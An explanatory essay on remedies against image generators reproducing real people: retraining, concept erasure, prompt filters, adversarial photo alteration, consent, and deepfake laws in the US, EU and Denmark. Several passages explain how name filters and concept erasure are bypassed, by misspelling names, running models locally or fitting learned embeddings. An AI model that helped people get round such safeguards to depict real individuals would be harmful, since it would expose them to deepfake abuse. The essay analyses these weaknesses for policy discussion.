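### Retraining a model or erasing a person from it

Retraining from scratch removes whatever the model learned from a person's photographs, if the developer has found them all. Verma and colleagues estimate that this costs roughly $600,000 per model, so a developer would probably collect removal requests and apply them together when training the next version. People who have downloaded the old version can keep using it.

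A model retrained without a person's photographs can't copy them, and it needs captioned pictures to learn which face goes with a name. But someone who has photographs of the person can still fit an embedding to them. This would probably produce a moderate likeness of many private individuals, as it has of synthetic people, but nobody has measured how often.

To prevent this by changing the training data, a developer would probably have to remove faces in general. A model trained only on blurred faces might be unable to draw Ana, but it also couldn't draw anyone else properly. Stability AI accidentally removed some faces with the adult-content filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and loosened the filter within weeks.

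Concept erasure takes much less compute than retraining and largely stops prompts containing a person's name from producing their likeness. But in Pham and colleagues' tests on two actors, learned embeddings still produced the right face in about two-thirds of pictures after erasure. Someone can also recover a memorised photograph after pruning by searching for other text vectors that trigger it.

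Erasure does little for a private person whose name never produced her face. To block embeddings of her, the developer would need to know what she looks like, so she would have to give photographs to a company she may not trust. The tests described so far also erased at most a few dozen concepts from a model, far fewer than the number of people who might request it.

### Filtering prompts and altering photographs

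A company that runs an image service can refuse prompts that contain a person's name. This is quick and doesn't affect the model's other abilities. It works less well for someone with a common name, since a filter for one Maria Silva would affect thousands of others, and a misspelling may get past it. It also depends on the company controlling the software, so someone who runs Stable Diffusion at home can use it without the filter.

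Users can also get a real person's picture without using a name. A prompt that mentions only clothing can produce a copy of a shop model's photograph, and a learned embedding doesn't need a name either.

Some tools let people alter their photographs before posting them. Anti-DreamBooth, released in 2023, makes small changes to the pixels that are meant to disrupt personalisation. Methods of this type turn the aim of textual inversion around. Instead of looking for a word vector that makes the model predict the noise well, they look for a change $\delta$ to the photograph $x$ that makes it predict the noise badly:

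$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t(x+\delta),t,\tau(y)\big)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $z_t(x+\delta)$ is the noisy latent of the altered photograph, and $\eta$ limits how much any pixel may change, so the picture still looks normal to people. If the protection works, a model fitted to the altered photographs produces distorted faces.

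The weakness is that $\delta$ depends on the model used to calculate it. Once other people have downloaded Ana's photograph, she can't change their copies, and they can wait for a model that responds differently to $\delta$. Ordinary processing, such as compression, can also weaken the changes. The tool protects only the pictures she alters, and many personalisation methods need only one photograph, which a friend, an employer or a school may already have posted.

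The table below compares the remedies and LAION's suggestion of taking photographs offline. Unless otherwise noted, the answers about embeddings assume that someone has new, unaltered photographs of the person.

| Remedy | Does it stop name prompts? | Does it stop copies of a training photograph? | Does it stop new embeddings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing links from a dataset | In future models, if few captioned photographs remain | In future models, if every duplicate is gone | No |
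| Opting out of training | In future models, if the developer finds most of the photographs | In future models, if the developer finds every duplicate | No |
| Retraining from scratch without the person | Yes, if the search was thorough | Yes, if no duplicate remains | Probably not |
| Erasing the person from a released model | Mostly | Often, but other text vectors may bring them back | Usually not |
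| Filtering names | Mostly, on a service the company controls | Only if the prompt includes the name | No |
| Altering photographs before posting | Probably not | Probably not | Sometimes, if all available photographs are altered |
| Taking photographs offline | Only in future models | Only in future models | Only if nobody kept or can take another photograph |

LAION was therefore partly right about taking photographs offline, which, unlike removing a link from a dataset, makes reference photographs harder to find. Few other steps do this. But it puts the work on families, who may not control the website or know that the picture is there. People would also have to give up sharing photographs because of what strangers might do with them.

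### Consent to training

A person may object to a company training on her photograph even if the model can never draw her. Parents who put a birthday picture on a family blog did not choose to help build a commercial image generator. Human Rights Watch also notes that many First Nations peoples in Australia restrict the reproduction of photographs of the dead during periods of mourning. Training on such a photograph could go against those wishes even if the model never reproduces it.

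Human Rights Watch also argues that children's photographs help models produce realistic pictures of other children, including the sexual images that some people make with these tools. This is plausible for the collection as a whole, since a model has to learn what children look like from its training images. The argument is much weaker for any one photograph, because Dai and Gifford's experiments suggest that leaving one person out of a large training set changes a model's typical pictures very little.

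It makes more sense to base consent to training on who may use a photograph, and for what purpose, than on whether the photograph made a measurable difference to the model. If a measurable difference were the test, almost nobody in a dataset of billions would have a say, even though the model could not exist without all their photographs together. On the view that consent is about use, Ana can object without showing that the model retained anything about her.

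A strict consent rule would probably end public image lists like LAION's, because getting permission from everyone pictured in billions of images is not practical. LAION defends open datasets because other researchers can inspect them and repeat experiments, and Human Rights Watch's investigation depended on that openness. If companies went on scraping privately, outsiders would find it harder to discover whose pictures they used, so a consent rule would also need some way to check private datasets.

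The Brazilian children's legal position was also disputed. Roytburg (2024) reported in *AI models illegally training on real children, including for explicit materials* that researchers considered some uses of children's details illegal. Human Rights Watch argued that Brazil's data protection law did not protect children well enough and called for an explicit ban on scraping their data into AI systems.

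### Consent to being depicted

Human Rights Watch asked separately for a ban on copying or manipulating children's likenesses without consent. The two demands need separate rules because a person can consent to either training on their photographs or use of their likeness without consenting to the other. Ana might sell a developer the right to train on her portraits but refuse to appear in an advertisement for a diet pill. Or she might keep every photograph out of the training data, and an acquaintance could still fit an embedding to five pictures from her social media account.

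Reported cases show why the second situation matters. According to Human Rights Watch, at least 85 girls from six Brazilian states reported that classmates had taken photographs from their social media profiles, used AI to make sexually explicit fakes and shared them. In June 2024, about 50 girls in Melbourne reported similar abuse, also using photographs from their profiles.

These counts include only girls who came forward, so they don't show how common the abuse is. Human Rights Watch doesn't identify the software used in each case, and some tools edit a photograph directly instead of fitting an embedding. But in both countries, the people who made the fakes already had pictures of their victims. Removing the girls' photographs from LAION would probably not have prevented the abuse.

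### Laws against unwanted depictions

Laws that regulate depictions of a person apply regardless of which images a model was trained on. The main federal law in the United States is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that the act's sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, described it in September 2026 as the only major AI-related bill the current Congress had turned into law.

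The victim doesn't have to prove that her photographs were in a training set. But the Act deals with publishing images and threatening to publish them, so it generally doesn't stop someone from fitting an embedding to an adult's photographs and keeping the results. It also doesn't cover a fake that shows her clothed and endorsing a product or a politician.

In June 2026, the European Parliament voted for an EU-wide ban on AI for sexualised deepfakes (Kammer, 2026, *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes*). Unlike a ban on publishing pictures, a ban on tools can apply before any pictures are published. It is easier to apply to an app sold for making such images than to a general image model that someone has adapted at home.

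The NO FAKES bill in the US Senate would cover more than sexual images. It would give everyone an intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness, and prohibit distributing unauthorised deepfakes or offering a product or service "primarily designed" to make them. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). On 30 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, but Cruz objected.

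Stable Diffusion's developer could argue that the ban on dedicated tools doesn't apply to it because the model has many uses, but an embedding of Ana has hardly any use except to generate her likeness. It is unclear whether such a file would count as a product or service. Someone who published pictures made with it would face a more direct claim.

The committee also limited liability for a deepfake that happens to resemble someone who isn't famous. Image generators invent faces, and some of them will look like real people by chance. If a user fits an embedding to Ana's photographs, the resemblance is deliberate, but she may struggle to prove it because the user could say that the model invented a woman who looked like her. The embedding file or the reference photographs would be much better evidence than the picture alone.

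Denmark's government introduced its own likeness bill on 8 October 2026, following a broad political agreement in June 2025. People would need consent to share realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice, and platforms would have to remove illegal ones quickly. The bill is meant to protect all citizens, with additional protection for artists' performances. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped the law could take effect at the start of 2027. Stampe had seen a photograph from her profile turned into a video in which she appeared to speak.

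### Parody, over-removal and enforcement

A right to control one's likeness can also be used to suppress criticism. Cruz asked whether NO FAKES might cover the AI-generated pictures that Trump posts, or satire from sites such as The Onion. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) argues in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress. Trendacosta (2026), also writing for the EFF, objects in *Tell Congress* that the bill adds another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the privacy harms of AI replicas.

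The bill exempts parody, news and documentaries, and it lets people challenge a mistaken removal, but a platform has to decide before any court does. A platform that fails to make a good-faith effort at removal could face a penalty of up to $750,000 for each embodiment of an unauthorised work. If it saw even a 1% risk of the maximum penalty for leaving up one disputed picture, the expected cost would be $7,500, far more than it is likely to earn from the post. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that this would push platforms to remove too much and that the system for challenging removals was unworkable.

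Some platforms, including TikTok and YouTube, support the bill. So does the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose open letter gathered more than 16,000 signatures. Actors have an interest in a right they can license. A schoolgirl with no career to protect would benefit mainly from getting the pictures taken down, and she may not have the money to sue.

The Danish bill faces a similar problem. It would allow satire, parody and political or social criticism unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe told B.T. that courts would have to decide when satire is only an excuse, and admitted that this would be hard. For example, she found the video of herself intrusive even if it carried a satire label.

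Model-hosting sites can remove models and embeddings of real people without waiting for a court. Civitai, a popular site for sharing Stable Diffusion models and embeddings, banned content depicting real people in May 2025, amid new laws and pressure from payment companies. Such a ban is easier to enforce than a rule about how people use a file, because it covers harmless portraits as well as abusive ones. It can also make embeddings of private individuals harder to find, including those whose subjects don't know they exist.

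It can't remove files that users have already downloaded, and it doesn't cover an embedding that someone fits at home and never uploads. In a case like the ones in Brazil and Melbourne, the first sign may be a picture being shared around a school. By then, the victim needs somebody to take the picture down and find out who made it, whatever the model was trained on.
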